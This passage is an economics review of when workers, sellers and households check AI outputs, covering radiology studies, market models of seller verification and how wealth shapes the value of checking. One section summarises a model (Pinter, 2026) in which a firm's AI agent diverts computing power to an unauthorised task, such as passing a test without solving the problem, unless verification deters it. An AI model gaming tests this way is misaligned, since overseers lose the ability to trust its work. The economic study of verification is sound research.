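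Radiologists in the experiment also made mistakes that the basic model rules out, according to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. One of the researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

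### Too little time, or the wrong idea of the AI

Huang and colleagues extend the model to workers who are short of time. In their example, a worker can spend at most 0.6 units of effort on a task. The worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 would prefer to work by hand, but that takes 1.0 units, so they have to delegate to AI. With so little checking skill, they don't find checking worth the effort, and the share of tasks done right falls from 75% to 65%. If the limit applied to average effort over many tasks, the worker could instead delegate 40% of them and do the rest by hand.

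Mistaken beliefs about the AI can have the same effect. Suppose this worker has enough time but thinks the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. They expect a payoff of 3.8 from delegating without checking and 3.5 from doing the task by hand, so they delegate and get 3.1. The mistake lowers the worker's payoff by 0.4 and the employer's by 2.3.

A worker who underestimates the AI does more by hand. This can help the employer when the worker is a poor checker, because it prevents harmful delegation, but it also keeps some good checkers from using AI when the employer would have gained. In Lijo's model of timed checking, when errors are common, a worker who thinks they are a tenth as common as they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes enough later trouble for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only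 7 minutes.

### Reviewers under time pressure

AI can put reviewers under time pressure by producing drafts quickly. *Like drinking from a firehose* (2026), a commentary from Victoria University of Wellington, describes a 50-page report that takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to review. It says that the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed this. These figures are rough estimates, not measurements.

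Direct evidence on what reviewers do when rushed is limited. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts, who estimated a percentage from tissue images with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure. With only 38 such cases, the study relied on descriptive statistics, so the difference in error size could be chance.

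*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Its data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, before and after the tool was introduced. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it, and the study can't establish which.

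If time pressure caused the deference, radiologists should have deferred more when they were busiest. They rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rejection rates were also similar on weekends and weekdays, and between radiologists who read many of these scans and those who read few. But none of these comparisons measures time pressure well, because a night shift can be quiet and the scan counts exclude every other kind of scan.

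Radiologists may save time with AI only on X-rays where it finds nothing abnormal. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* measured reading times for 18,680 routine chest X-rays in 2021. When the AI found nothing abnormal, reading took an average of 10.8 seconds with AI and 13.1 seconds without it. When the AI found something, reading took about 18.5 seconds with or without AI. Spending less time on X-rays the AI has cleared is sensible if the AI rarely misses anything, and risky otherwise.

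Other clinicians check a great deal. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time. For AI-written clinical notes, *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. It also cites a study in which human review of notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians are personally responsible for what they send and sign, so their own D is probably high, and the model predicts that such workers will check.

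Reviewers with less at stake seem to check less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too heavily on AI and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks like their real work found weak effects or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the AI's advice properly.

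Professionals using AI can also work faster but make more mistakes. Lijo reanalyzes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4, now an old model, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also received an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that AI was worth using on this problem only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have had too little at stake to check it carefully, as in the model of Huang and colleagues. Lijo notes that the published data can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could by varying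 the stakes or telling participants how often the AI was wrong.

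## When sellers or other users do the checking

A seller can check answers before users see them, which could help people who lack the time or skill to check for themselves. But users can rarely see how carefully a seller checked, so the seller needs some other reason to make the effort. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) studies sellers who check because they fear losing customers.

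### Why a seller would check out of sight

In this model, competing sellers buy answers from an AI model, check them and resell them. Each seller announces a price and the AI model it uses, but nobody else can see how much the seller checks. A customer buys one answer per period and stays until an answer turns out to be wrong, then leaves the market for good.

Let ε₀ be the AI model's own error rate and ε the rate after checking. A seller who skips the check saves c but raises the chance of an error from ε to ε₀. The seller therefore checks only if

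c ≤ δ(ε₀ − ε)F,

where F is the value to the seller of a customer's future business. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the seller values next period's income compared with today's.

If future business is worth nothing, δ and the right-hand side are both zero, so the seller never checks. Customers expect this and pay only what the AI model's answer costs the seller. Sellers can then compete only by choosing a better AI model. A website owner who expects each visitor to come only once is close to this case.

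A seller who cares about future profit will check answers only if keeping the customer is worth enough. In Iyidogan and Ozkes' numerical example, the discount factor δ is 0.95, and the cheaper of two AI models costs 0.05 per answer and is wrong 20% of the time. Checking with effort e costs e²/8 and multiplies the error rate by exp(−0.7e), so one unit of effort costs 0.125 and cuts the error rate to 9.9%. The seller will make that effort only if the customer's future business is worth at least about 1.31, the value at which the discounted expected benefit of checking equals its cost (0.95 × 0.101 × 1.31 = 0.125).

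To make a customer worth that much, the seller must earn a profit of 0.19 per answer. The price is then 0.36, more than half of which is profit. Competition can't remove this profit, because a seller that charged less would lose too little when a customer left, and customers would expect it to skip the check.

In the model, customers notice every error, which is unrealistic for many AI answers. If they noticed only three errors in ten, the seller would need a profit of about 0.34 per answer to make the same check worthwhile, and the price would rise to about 0.52. Customers who are bad at spotting errors would have to pay more for the same quality or accept less checking.

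### What high-stakes users get in a mixed market

Users in the example have either low stakes (V = 1, D = 1.5) or high stakes (V = 3, D = 10). Sellers offer everyone the same product, and competition pushes them to choose the one best for the average user. They can also switch to a more accurate AI model, which is wrong 13% of the time but costs 0.30 per answer. The table shows the results of Iyidogan and Ozkes' formulas for different mixes of users.

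| High-stakes users | AI model | Checking effort | Error rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Cheaper | 1.0 | 9.9% | 0.36 |
| Just under 26% | Cheaper | 1.4 | 7.4% | 0.56 |
| Just over 26% | Cleaner | 1.0 | 6.5% | 0.64 |
| 60% | Cleaner | 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.88 |
| 100% | Cleaner | 1.9 | 3.4% | 1.17 |

Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that, for a fixed AI model, sellers check more as the share of high-stakes users rises. If sellers can choose the model, they switch to the more accurate one when that share passes about 26%, and then check less. Errors still fall, because the better model prevents more errors than the reduced checking lets through.

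Low-stakes users limit how far a seller can reduce errors, because more checking raises the price and they will only pay so much. With the cheaper AI model, checking reaches that limit at an effort of about 1.97. Iyidogan and Ozkes report an error rate below 2% at that point, but their formula gives 5.0%. The same effort with the more accurate model would give 3.3%, but that model reaches the price limit at a lower effort, where the error rate is about 4.7%.

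When most users in a market have low stakes, high-stakes users get a product designed for the low-stakes majority. If only 5% of users have high stakes, they face an error rate of 9.9%, almost three times the rate in a market with only high-stakes users. Their expected damage is 0.99 per answer instead of 0.34.

But they also pay much less. After they pay the price, an answer is worth 1.35 to them in the mixed market and 1.39 in their own. They gain more from staying in the market longer, since the first error comes after about 29 answers on average instead of 10. This benefit is large only because users in the model leave forever after one error. Someone who could forgive a mistake or change sellers would gain less.

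If sellers could offer two products, high-stakes users would choose the better-checked one at 1.17, and low-stakes users would choose the one at 0.31, which has an error rate of 10.8%. Both groups would be better off by their own reckoning. Users would be at risk if they chose the cheap product for a high-stakes question because they couldn't afford the better one or didn't realise how much they had to lose, as could easily happen to the tenant with the eviction notice.

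Iyidogan and Ozkes predict from their model that markets in law and medicine will produce more heavily checked and more expensive AI services, but they have not tested this on real sellers. The prediction depends on the mix of users in each market. A specialist tool for lawyers has mostly high-stakes users, while a general chatbot that answers legal questions also serves people asking for recipes.

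### Do careful users protect careless ones?

Users in this model know the error rate to expect at each price, but many real users don't. Those who don't might still be safe if enough others are careful. This is the informed-minority argument, which economists first made about prices.

In Salop and Stiglitz's *Bargains and Ripoffs* (1977), as summarized in Varian's *A Model of Sales* (1980), some shoppers know every store's price and go to a cheap one, while the rest choose a store at random. The informed shoppers keep some stores cheap, which also benefits uninformed shoppers who happen to choose one. But expensive stores can survive on the other uninformed shoppers, so informed shoppers only partially protect the uninformed.

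*Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) extends the argument to contract terms. A firm selling to a mass market can't cheaply tell careful customers from careless ones, so it offers everyone the same deal. If enough customers compare deals, the firm has to offer a good one. Schwartz and Wilde therefore want regulators to ask whether a market is competitive instead of whether the typical customer is well informed.

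How many careful customers are enough? Suppose an AI company earns 40 cents per answer and could save another 10 cents by no longer checking. Careful users would notice and leave, while the others would stay. If a is the share of careful users, the company would earn (1 − a) × 50 cents per original user instead of 40 cents. It keeps checking as long as a is at least 20%. In general, the required share is

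s/(s + m),

where s is the saving per answer and m is the profit per answer with checking. These figures are invented, and real estimates of the share vary widely. Schwartz and Wilde quote a US senator who thought 10% of borrowers could police the market for credit, and a national commission that put the figure between a third and a half. Neither explained where its number came from.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested the argument on software licences by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it. Opening it took almost no effort, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was reading and understanding the terms.

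If just 0.2% of users were careful, the company in the example would keep checking only if stopping saved it less than about 0.2% of its profit per answer. But people have unusually little reason to check licences, since few suffer from a bad term, whereas chatbot users sometimes discover that an answer was wrong. Reviewers and independent testers can also warn people who never check anything themselves.

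The argument is weaker for AI answers than for prices and licences. A price or licence is the same for everyone, so one person's check applies to all. But an accountant who finds a mistake in a chatbot's tax advice learns little about whether the tenant's filing deadline is right. The tenant benefits only if the company responds by fixing something that affects both answers, such as the model or its search tool.

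Personal answers also make it easier to treat customers differently. Schwartz and Wilde explain why this is hard for an ordinary shop. Suppose half of its 100 customers are experts who can tell good widgets from bad ones, and the shop stocks 50 of each. The experts want all 50 good widgets, but the other customers choose at random and take about 25 of them. The shop runs short of good widgets, and some experts go elsewhere. If it stocks 75 good widgets, the non-experts take about 37 of them, and it still runs short.

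An AI company doesn't have this problem, because it sends each answer to a particular user, so nobody else can get the expert's carefully checked answer by luck. In principle, the company could also guess from the wording of a question how much the user knows. Schwartz and Wilde thought new-car dealers could similarly learn enough about each customer to offer some of them a worse deal.

Free and paid tiers can separate careful users from others without the company having to guess who is careful. Suppose 250 of an AI company's 1,000 users are careful, which is above the 20% threshold. If 200 careful users and 100 others buy the paid version, careful users make up 67% of the paid tier but only 7% of the free one. The company would then have a reason to keep checking paid answers and stop checking free ones. Schwartz and Wilde recognise that if firms can sort customers by knowledge, careful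 customers no longer protect the others.

Free users might keep some protection if the company uses the free tier to attract paying customers, who would judge the product by its free answers. Whether free models are less accurate is an empirical question. Schwartz and Wilde also note that poor consumers often buy in separate markets. Careful shoppers in other markets then do little to protect them, even if no firm deliberately treats anyone differently.

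The argument also depends on customers being able to judge quality at some point. Schwartz and Wilde leave out services whose quality a customer may never learn, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. Advice against appealing a benefits decision is similar, since someone who follows it may never find out that the appeal would have succeeded.

### When the damage falls on outsiders

Even a well-informed seller and customer may skip a check when someone else would bear the damage. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu extend this problem to the whole economy. In their account, firms use AI for a task when AI costs less than a worker's wage, and they check the result when a check costs less than their budget for it.

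In their model, the cost of automating a task falls in proportion as computing power grows. The cost of checking is

wage × delay ÷ experience,

where the delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and experience is what human checkers have learned from doing such work. More computing power doesn't reduce this cost. As AI gets cheaper, firms hand it more tasks, including many they can't afford to check.

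Suppose AI is cheaper than people for 40% of tasks, and firms can afford to check half of those, leaving 20% of all tasks unchecked. If computing power doubles, AI becomes cheaper for 80% of tasks, and if firms can still afford to check half of those, the unchecked share rises to 40%. It would rise to 48% if checkers also lost experience and firms could afford to check only two-fifths of the tasks done by AI.

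Checkers could lose experience because AI takes over the routine work that junior staff learn from. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports an estimate, cited by Catalini and colleagues, that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. This fall is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

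Like the housing charity, a firm that counts only its own losses will leave much of the AI's work unchecked. Competition also discourages checking, because a firm that waits for checks may lose business to one that doesn't. Damage can also accumulate unnoticed, as in Catalini and colleagues' example of software that passes all its tests but contains a security flaw that no one discovers for years.

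*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows that firms don't always buy too little checking. In the paper's model, each firm's AI agent divides its computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. The firm can pay for verification, which makes the score harder to earn and so gives the agent less reason to pursue it.

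A firm that verifies more gets more useful work from its agent, but if all firms verify more, they produce more and compete for the same workers, which raises wages. Useful AI work has to be combined with this more expensive labor, so it becomes less profitable, and the agents return some of their computing power to the unauthorised task. Each owner ignores this effect and so overestimates what verification will achieve. If diverted computing power harms nobody outside the firm, people would be better off if all firms bought slightly less verification.

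Pinter then adds the risk of a loss that destroys part of every firm's output and becomes more likely as agents divert more computing power. Verification therefore also protects other firms, but owners ignore that benefit. Whether owners buy too much or too little verification depends on which effect is larger.

In Pinter's numerical example, the common loss has a probability of about 4% and would destroy half of all output. The formulas imply that higher wages cancel only about 6% of the reduction in diverted computing power that each owner expects. The benefit of a lower common risk is roughly four times the loss from this wage effect, so owners in the example buy too little verification.

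The wage effect could matter more if the common risk were smaller. When Pinter asked language models for plausible values, their central assessments implied a probability of only 0.1–1.3% and a loss of 10–20% of income. These are guesses by AI models, so they can't settle the question.

The two models differ mainly in how they treat wages. Catalini and colleagues take wages and firms' checking budgets as given in their core model, while Pinter lets wages respond when all firms change their behavior. If wages were fixed in Pinter's model, owners would have no reason to buy too much verification, and they would buy too little whenever there was any common risk. The wage effect matters little for a single decision, such as whether the charity tests its chatbot, because one charity's checking won't change wages.

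Pinter finds a clearer result for how firms divide their spending between AI capacity and verification. If there is any common risk, moving a little money from capacity to verification, relative to what firms would choose on their own, makes people better off. Useful output doesn't fall, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity, and a common loss becomes less likely.

### When one person's checking helps another

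In Bos and Bosi (2026), *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, checking becomes more useful when the people around you also check, whereas in the informed-minority argument one person's checking substitutes for another's. For example, two tenants who have both looked up the rules can compare what they found and resolve a disagreement, but a tenant whose neighbors only repeat what a chatbot told them has nothing reliable to compare.

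In this model, each person's best level of effort equals a basic amount plus a multiple of their neighbors' average effort. Suppose the basic amount is 1 and the multiple is 0.5. Someone whose neighbors never check makes an effort of 1. If everyone responds to their neighbors, effort settles at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

A drop in the basic amount is amplified in the same way. If it falls from 1 to 0.8, effort falls from 2 to 1.6, twice the original drop. Bos and Bosi assume that the basic amount falls as people rely more on AI and as its output becomes more distorted, because checking then takes longer or becomes less reliable. The opposite is also plausible, since a higher error rate often makes checking a single answer more worthwhile.

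Bos and Bosi also conclude that better-connected people check more. But they assume that everyone divides the same total amount of attention among their neighbors, and under that assumption their equations give everyone the same effort, whatever their position in the network. Differences in effort would have to come from something else, such as how much time people have.

Suppose half of people have a basic effort of 1 and the other half, who have less free time, have a basic effort of 0.5. If each group listens only to its own members, their efforts settle at 2 and 1. If everyone listens equally to both groups, they settle at 1.75 and 1.25. Listening to both groups therefore leads people with less free time to check more and the others to check less.

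This result depends on checks reinforcing each other. Bos and Bosi assume this without deriving or testing it. If tenants trusted one neighbor to look up the rules for everyone, that neighbor's effort would make the others check less, but they would be well protected as long as the neighbor got the rules right.

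## How wealth changes the decision to check

In Kuhle's model, a dollar counts the same whoever loses it, so if a wrong answer costs $1,000 and a perfect check costs $20, everyone should check once the error rate passes 2%. But a $1,000 loss that annoys one household can make another miss a rent payment.

There appears to be no published model in which a user's wealth directly affects the decision to verify an AI's answer. Iyidogan and Ozkes let users differ in what they gain and lose, and Huang and colleagues let workers differ in skill and efficiency, but neither model includes differences in wealth. Economists have studied the related question of how much investors and savers spend on information. Their work and the standard theory of risk suggest that poorer people sometimes have more reason to check than richer people, and sometimes less. The dollar figures in the worked examples below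 are invented.

### The same loss for everyone

Suppose a household's satisfaction depends on the logarithm of its wealth, so that losing half of everything hurts equally whether the household starts with $2,000 or $200,000. Economists call this logarithmic utility. With wealth W, trusting the answer gives an average utility of (1 − ε) ln W + ε ln(W − D), and a perfect check gives ln(W − c). Like Kuhle's comparison of trusting and checking, the formula leaves out V. Checking is better when

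ε > ln(W/(W − c)) / ln(W/(W − D)).

If a mistake does D = $1,000 of damage and a check costs c = $20, a household with $2,000 should check once the error rate passes 1.45%, and one with $200,000 should check at about 2%. The poorer household has more reason to check because a mistake would cost it half its wealth. At an error rate of 5%, it would pay up to $68 for a perfect check, while the richer household would pay up to $50, the expected damage.

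The difference is small unless the loss would take a large share of the household's wealth. A household with $20,000 has a threshold of 1.95%, almost the same as the richest household's. Studies of saving and investment often assume that people dislike risk more than logarithmic utility implies. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 3 instead of the logarithm's 1, the poorest household's threshold falls to 0.7%, while the richest household's stays at about 2%.

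This can reverse the decision of the tenant with the eviction notice. Having the lawyer check the answer cost $250 and prevented an expected $196 of damage, so the tenant did better on average by trusting the chatbot. With logarithmic utility, paying the lawyer is better if the tenant's total resources, including wages they will soon earn, are below about $11,000.

### Losses that grow with wealth

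Richer people often have more at stake in the same question. A mistake in investing a pension costs more if the pension is large. The table compares a fixed loss of $1,000 with a loss of a tenth of the household's wealth, and the check still costs $20.

| Wealth | Threshold if $1,000 is at risk | Threshold if a tenth of wealth is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1.45% | 9.5% |
| $5,000 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
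| $20,000 | 1.95% | 0.95% |
| $200,000 | 2.0% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the poorest household would lose only $200, so a $20 check is rarely worth it. The richest would lose $20,000 and should check almost everything. A small increase in the stakes can outweigh the poorer household's greater fear of loss. If the household with $2,000 stands to lose $1,000, the one with $200,000 has more reason to check once it stands to lose about $1,375.

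*The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income* (Arrow, 1986) offers an explanation for why investment income is distributed more unequally than wages. In its model, an investor can pay for a more precise forecast before deciding where to put their money. A forecast of a given precision costs every investor the same, but a more precise one is worth more to someone investing a larger sum.

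If nobody could buy information, rich and poor investors would earn the same average return. When investors can buy it, Arrow's formulas imply that those below a certain level of wealth buy none, while those above it spend a third of each additional dollar on information. The table assumes a cut-off of $6,000.

| Initial wealth | Spending on information | Average final wealth, compared with buying no information |
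|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0 | The same |
| $12,000 | $2,000 | 8% higher |
| $60,000 | $18,000 | 85% higher |

The richest investor starts with five times as much as the middle one and ends with 8.6 times as much on average.

Arrow thought the model exaggerated the effect, since it implies that someone with 100 times as much to invest earns about ten times the return. He suggested that rich people's time is more valuable, so they give up more by spending it gathering information, and that information can remove only part of the uncertainty. The second point applies strongly to checking an AI's answer. Once a lawyer has confirmed a filing deadline, a rich tenant gains almost nothing by paying a second lawyer to check it.

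Peress (2004), in *Wealth, Information Acquisition, and Portfolio Choice*, uses costly information to explain why wealthier households put a larger share of their money into risky assets. The explanation only requires rich people to be more willing to risk a given number of dollars, not a given share of their wealth, because buying information then makes risky assets more attractive to them. Peress also finds that costly information increases wealth inequality. Peress (2011), in *Erratum*, corrects an error in the model by having investors learn about a stock's average payoff instead of its actual one, and reports that the conclusions still hold.

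Real investors only partly fit the theory. *Investment in Financial Information and Portfolio Performance* (Guiso and Jappelli, 2018) reports a survey of 1,834 customers of an Italian bank. More than a third spent no time gathering financial information. Wealthier customers spent more time on it, but moving from the bottom to the top quarter of wealth reduced the chance of spending no time by only two percentage points. Five more years of education reduced it by nine points, and being in the group most willing to take risks reduced it by 26.

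Gathering information didn't clearly help customers, either. Those who spent two to four hours a week on it earned slightly higher average returns than those who spent no time, but they took much more risk, so their return per unit of risk was 27% lower. Guiso and Jappelli think overconfidence is the likely reason. If so, richer people may check more without making better decisions.

### When it pays to stay ignorant

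Lusardi, Michaud and Mitchell (2014), in *Optimal Financial Knowledge and Wealth Inequality*, apply a similar argument to learning about finance. In their simplest example, a person earns income y, spends part of it, saves part, and uses the rest to learn how to earn a higher return on the savings. Raising the return costs the same number of dollars for everyone. With logarithmic utility, the person retires with wealth of

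y² / ((2 + 1/β)²π),

where π is the cost of raising the return factor by one unit and β is the weight the person gives to the future. Someone with twice the income therefore retires with four times the wealth. Both people spend the same share of their income on learning, but the richer one can buy twice as much knowledge and use it on twice the savings. If neither could learn, twice the income would bring only twice the wealth.

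Lusardi and colleagues then simulated people from age 25 onward, adding uncertain income, medical bills and public benefits. Everyone started with no financial knowledge. For many, the best choice was to learn so little that by retirement they could expect at most one extra percentage point of return a year. This was true of 54% of those who had not finished high school, 37% of high school graduates and 21% of those with at least some college education.

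In a model by Lusardi and colleagues, retirement wealth became more unequal when people could acquire financial knowledge. The college group's wealth relative to income rose from 1.8 times to 2.45 times that of the group without a high school diploma, close to the ratio of 2.41 found in survey data. They estimate that financial knowledge accounts for 30–40% of inequality in retirement wealth.

The model uses some plausible values from other research instead of estimating every part, and it is based on white American men. The simulated groups differ in education, life expectancy and pensions as well as income. The results therefore support the mechanism more than they measure the effect of wealth alone. The mechanism also depends on using the same knowledge for decades, whereas one check of a chatbot's answer usually helps with a single decision.

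Public benefits can also reduce a poor household's reason to check. Suppose benefits keep the household with $2,000 from falling below $1,500. A wrong answer that would have cost it $1,000 now costs it only $500, which raises its threshold from 1.45% to 3.5%, above that of the household with $200,000. In the simulation by Lusardi and colleagues, a guaranteed minimum income had only a small effect on wealth inequality. Benefits offer little protection if the wrong answer is about the benefits themselves, such as a chatbot telling an eligible family not to apply.

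### Cheaper checks and the gap between rich and poor

Lowering the price of a check may not help poor people most, even if the price is what keeps them from using it. *Information and Inequality* (Lei, 2019) finds that cheaper information helps richer investors more than poorer ones. Everyone in the model starts with the same wealth, but some are lucky early on. They use their gains to buy information about their own investments, which leads them to put more into assets with higher average returns.

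Lei used falling hedge fund fees to estimate that information became 11 times cheaper for the median US household between 1981 and 2014. In Lei's model, this raises the share of wealth held by the richest 1% from 24.4% to 32.7%. The actual share reached 37.2%, so cheaper information could explain about two-thirds of the increase. However, hedge fund fees are an indirect measure of the cost of information, and the calculation assumes the economy had fully adjusted by 2014.

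Investors in this model can always pay for more precision, but a user can stop once they have checked an answer thoroughly. Suppose the error rate is 5% and a wrong answer costs a tenth of a household's wealth. A household with $200,000 will pay up to about $1,050 for a perfect check, and one with $2,000 will pay up to about $10.50. If the price of a check falls from $2,000 to $100, only the richer household starts checking, and a gap in checking opens between them. If the price then falls to $5, the poorer household also checks, and the gap closes.

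### When a household lacks the time or cash

Many checks take time rather than money, and an hour usually costs a low earner less in lost wages. Suppose a check takes an hour, which is worth $15 to the household with $2,000 and $150 to the one with $200,000. If both have $1,000 at stake, the poorer household should check when the error rate is above 1.1%, and the richer one only when it is above 15%. If both have a tenth of their wealth at stake, the threshold is 7.1% for the poorer household and 0.7% for the richer one. The richer household still has more reason to check, but the gap is much smaller than with a $20 fee.

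But a person's hourly wage can be a poor measure of how much they lose by spending time on a check. Someone who can't choose their shifts may risk losing their job by taking an hour off to call a court office, and a parent with no childcare may have no free hour at all. A person with a slow or expensive internet connection needs more time or money to do the same check.

People in difficult conditions don't always check less. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey about the extra work people do to make AI usable, found that respondents who faced more kinds of this work tended to check more. They may have done so because the AI made more mistakes for them, but the survey alone can't show that.

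People can also lack the cash for a check that they value at more than its price. A tenant might have total resources of $6,000, nearly all of it wages they have not yet earned. With logarithmic utility, this tenant would pay up to about $330 to have the lawyer check the chatbot's deadline. But with $100 in the bank and no way to borrow, they can't pay the $250 fee, so the lawyer doesn't check the answer.

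This tenant does care about errors, and would hire the lawyer if they could get an interest-free loan. The same loan would make no difference to a tenant who thought the check was worth only $100. An expensive loan might not help either tenant. If borrowing the $250 adds $100 in fees, the check costs $350, which is more than the first tenant is willing to pay.

Zerhoudi's simulated users have an effort budget, and answers that are harder to assess need more effort, so a tired user can still do easy checks but not hard ones. Similarly, the tenant with $100 can spend $30 worth of time on the court's website but can't hire the lawyer. The lack of cash does little harm if the rule is easy to find, but matters much more when only an expert could recognise the mistake.

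Lusardi and colleagues cite an average price of about $250 an hour for financial advice. They also report that 11% of Americans without a high school diploma use professional financial advisers, compared with 45% of college graduates. Part of this difference could come from a shortage of cash or, as in Arrow's model, from having less to invest.

Being close to a borrowing limit can also make information more valuable. Broer, Kohlhas and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, model households that pay to learn about the economy before deciding how much to save. The value of this information to unemployed households first rises, then falls, then rises again with wealth:

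- Those who will be at the borrowing limit whatever happens gain nothing from it, because it can't change what they do.
- Those with slightly more gain a great deal, because they have little to fall back on if they save too little.
- Those in the middle gain less, because news about jobs and news about investment returns partly cancel out in their savings decisions.
- The wealthy gain more again, because most of their resources are in investments.

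For employed households, the value simply starts low and rises with wealth.

Broer and colleagues compared this with US survey data from 2013 to 2020. The poorest tenth of households judged the chance of rising unemployment about as accurately as the wealthiest fifth, and accuracy rose with wealth only above the poorest fifth. The researchers used professional forecasters' average estimate as the correct answer because nobody can observe the true probability. The comparison concerns forecasts rather than AI answers, but it is evidence against assuming that the poorest people are always the least informed.

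A tenant can be in the first of these positions too. If they can't get to court on any of the remaining days, checking whether the chatbot gave the right day is worthless, even though the stakes are high and the check may be free.

### Who can recognise a mistake

The risk-neutral rule does not depend on wealth. If D = $1,000 and c = $20, a person who catches 90% of errors should check when the error rate is above 2.2%, while someone who catches 30% should check only when it is above 6.7%.

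Poorer users fear losses more, but they can still have less reason to check if they are also less skilled at it. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is 5.0% for a household with $2,000 that catches 30% of errors, and 2.2% for one with $200,000 that catches 90%. The poorer household would have more reason to check than the richer one if it could catch at least about 66% of errors.

In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) argues that people need some prior knowledge to notice when an answer doesn't fit what they know, and the habit of acting on their doubts when an answer sounds confident. Because students differ in both, Kubsch expects that giving a whole class the same AI tool would widen the gap between better-prepared and less-prepared students. The argument is theoretical, and Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has tested its main claim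 about the habit, especially for answers that are confident and wrong.

Skill at checking answers is also distinct from wealth. A retired court clerk living on a small pension may immediately spot a wrong filing deadline that a wealthy surgeon might miss. But the surgeon can hire a lawyer, and a poor tenant who lacks the skill usually can't, so low skill does more harm when a person is also short of money.

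### Being unchecked and being worse off

People who act on unchecked answers aren't necessarily worse off than they would be without AI. Kubsch notes that advice fitted to a person's situation used to require an expert's time, "when it could be had at all", and now costs almost nothing. Without AI, someone who can't afford an expert may get no answer.

Suppose a missed deadline costs a tenant $4,000. Without advice, the tenant misses it 30% of the time. A chatbot gives the wrong date 10% of the time. A lawyer charges $600 to answer the question from scratch and makes a mistake 2% of the time. Checking the chatbot's answer is quicker, so the lawyer charges $250 for that. The lawyer catches 98% of the chatbot's errors and corrects them.

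| What the tenant does | Chance of missing the deadline | Expected loss, including fees |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | 30% | $1,200 |
| Trusts the chatbot | 10% | $400 |
| Pays the lawyer for advice | 2% | $680 |
| Pays the lawyer to check the chatbot | 0.2% | $258 |

Once the chatbot is available, a tenant who could never afford the lawyer goes from no advice to unchecked advice and gains $800 on average. A tenant who used to pay for the lawyer's advice now pays only to have the chatbot's answer checked, and gains $422 on average. Although the poorer tenant is 50 times as likely as the richer one to miss the deadline, the poorer tenant gains more from AI, and the difference between their expected losses falls from $520 to $142.

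Whether a chatbot leaves the poorer tenant better off depends on what they would otherwise have done. Suppose a charity used to run a free advice line that was wrong 2% of the time, which gave the tenant an expected loss of $80. If the charity closes the line because tenants can now ask a chatbot, that expected loss rises to $400. Trusting the chatbot may still be the tenant's best remaining choice, but they are worse off than before.

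People can also make themselves worse off by misjudging the error rate. If the chatbot were wrong 40% of the time, trusting it would cost an average of $1,600, more than having no advice, but a tenant who believed the rate was 10% would still trust it. People can be sure that an extra option won't leave them worse off on average only if they know the error rate and keep all their old options.

People who check an answer can still bear a heavier burden than people who don't. In the first example, where everyone has $1,000 at stake, suppose the error rate is 1.7%. The household with $2,000 pays $20 for a check, or 1% of its wealth. The household with $200,000 trusts the answer and loses $17 on average, less than 0.01% of its wealth. Counting unchecked answers would therefore mislead us about who AI errors hurt most, because all the unchecked errors fall on the richer household.

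### When unchecked answers fall on the poor

Unchecked answers should be most concentrated among poorer people when a reliable check costs a fixed amount of cash and the stakes grow with wealth. This is often true of questions about investments and taxes. A family with $500 in savings may sensibly follow a chatbot's advice on where to keep it, while a family with $500,000 pays an adviser. The poorer family will act on more wrong answers to such questions, but each will cost it little in dollars.

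Richer people should leave more answers unchecked than poorer people when everyone has a similar sum at stake and anyone can do the check in a few minutes. Examples might include questions about a late-payment fee or a shop's return policy. Richer people have less to fear from a mistake in these cases, and they usually lose more by spending time on the check.

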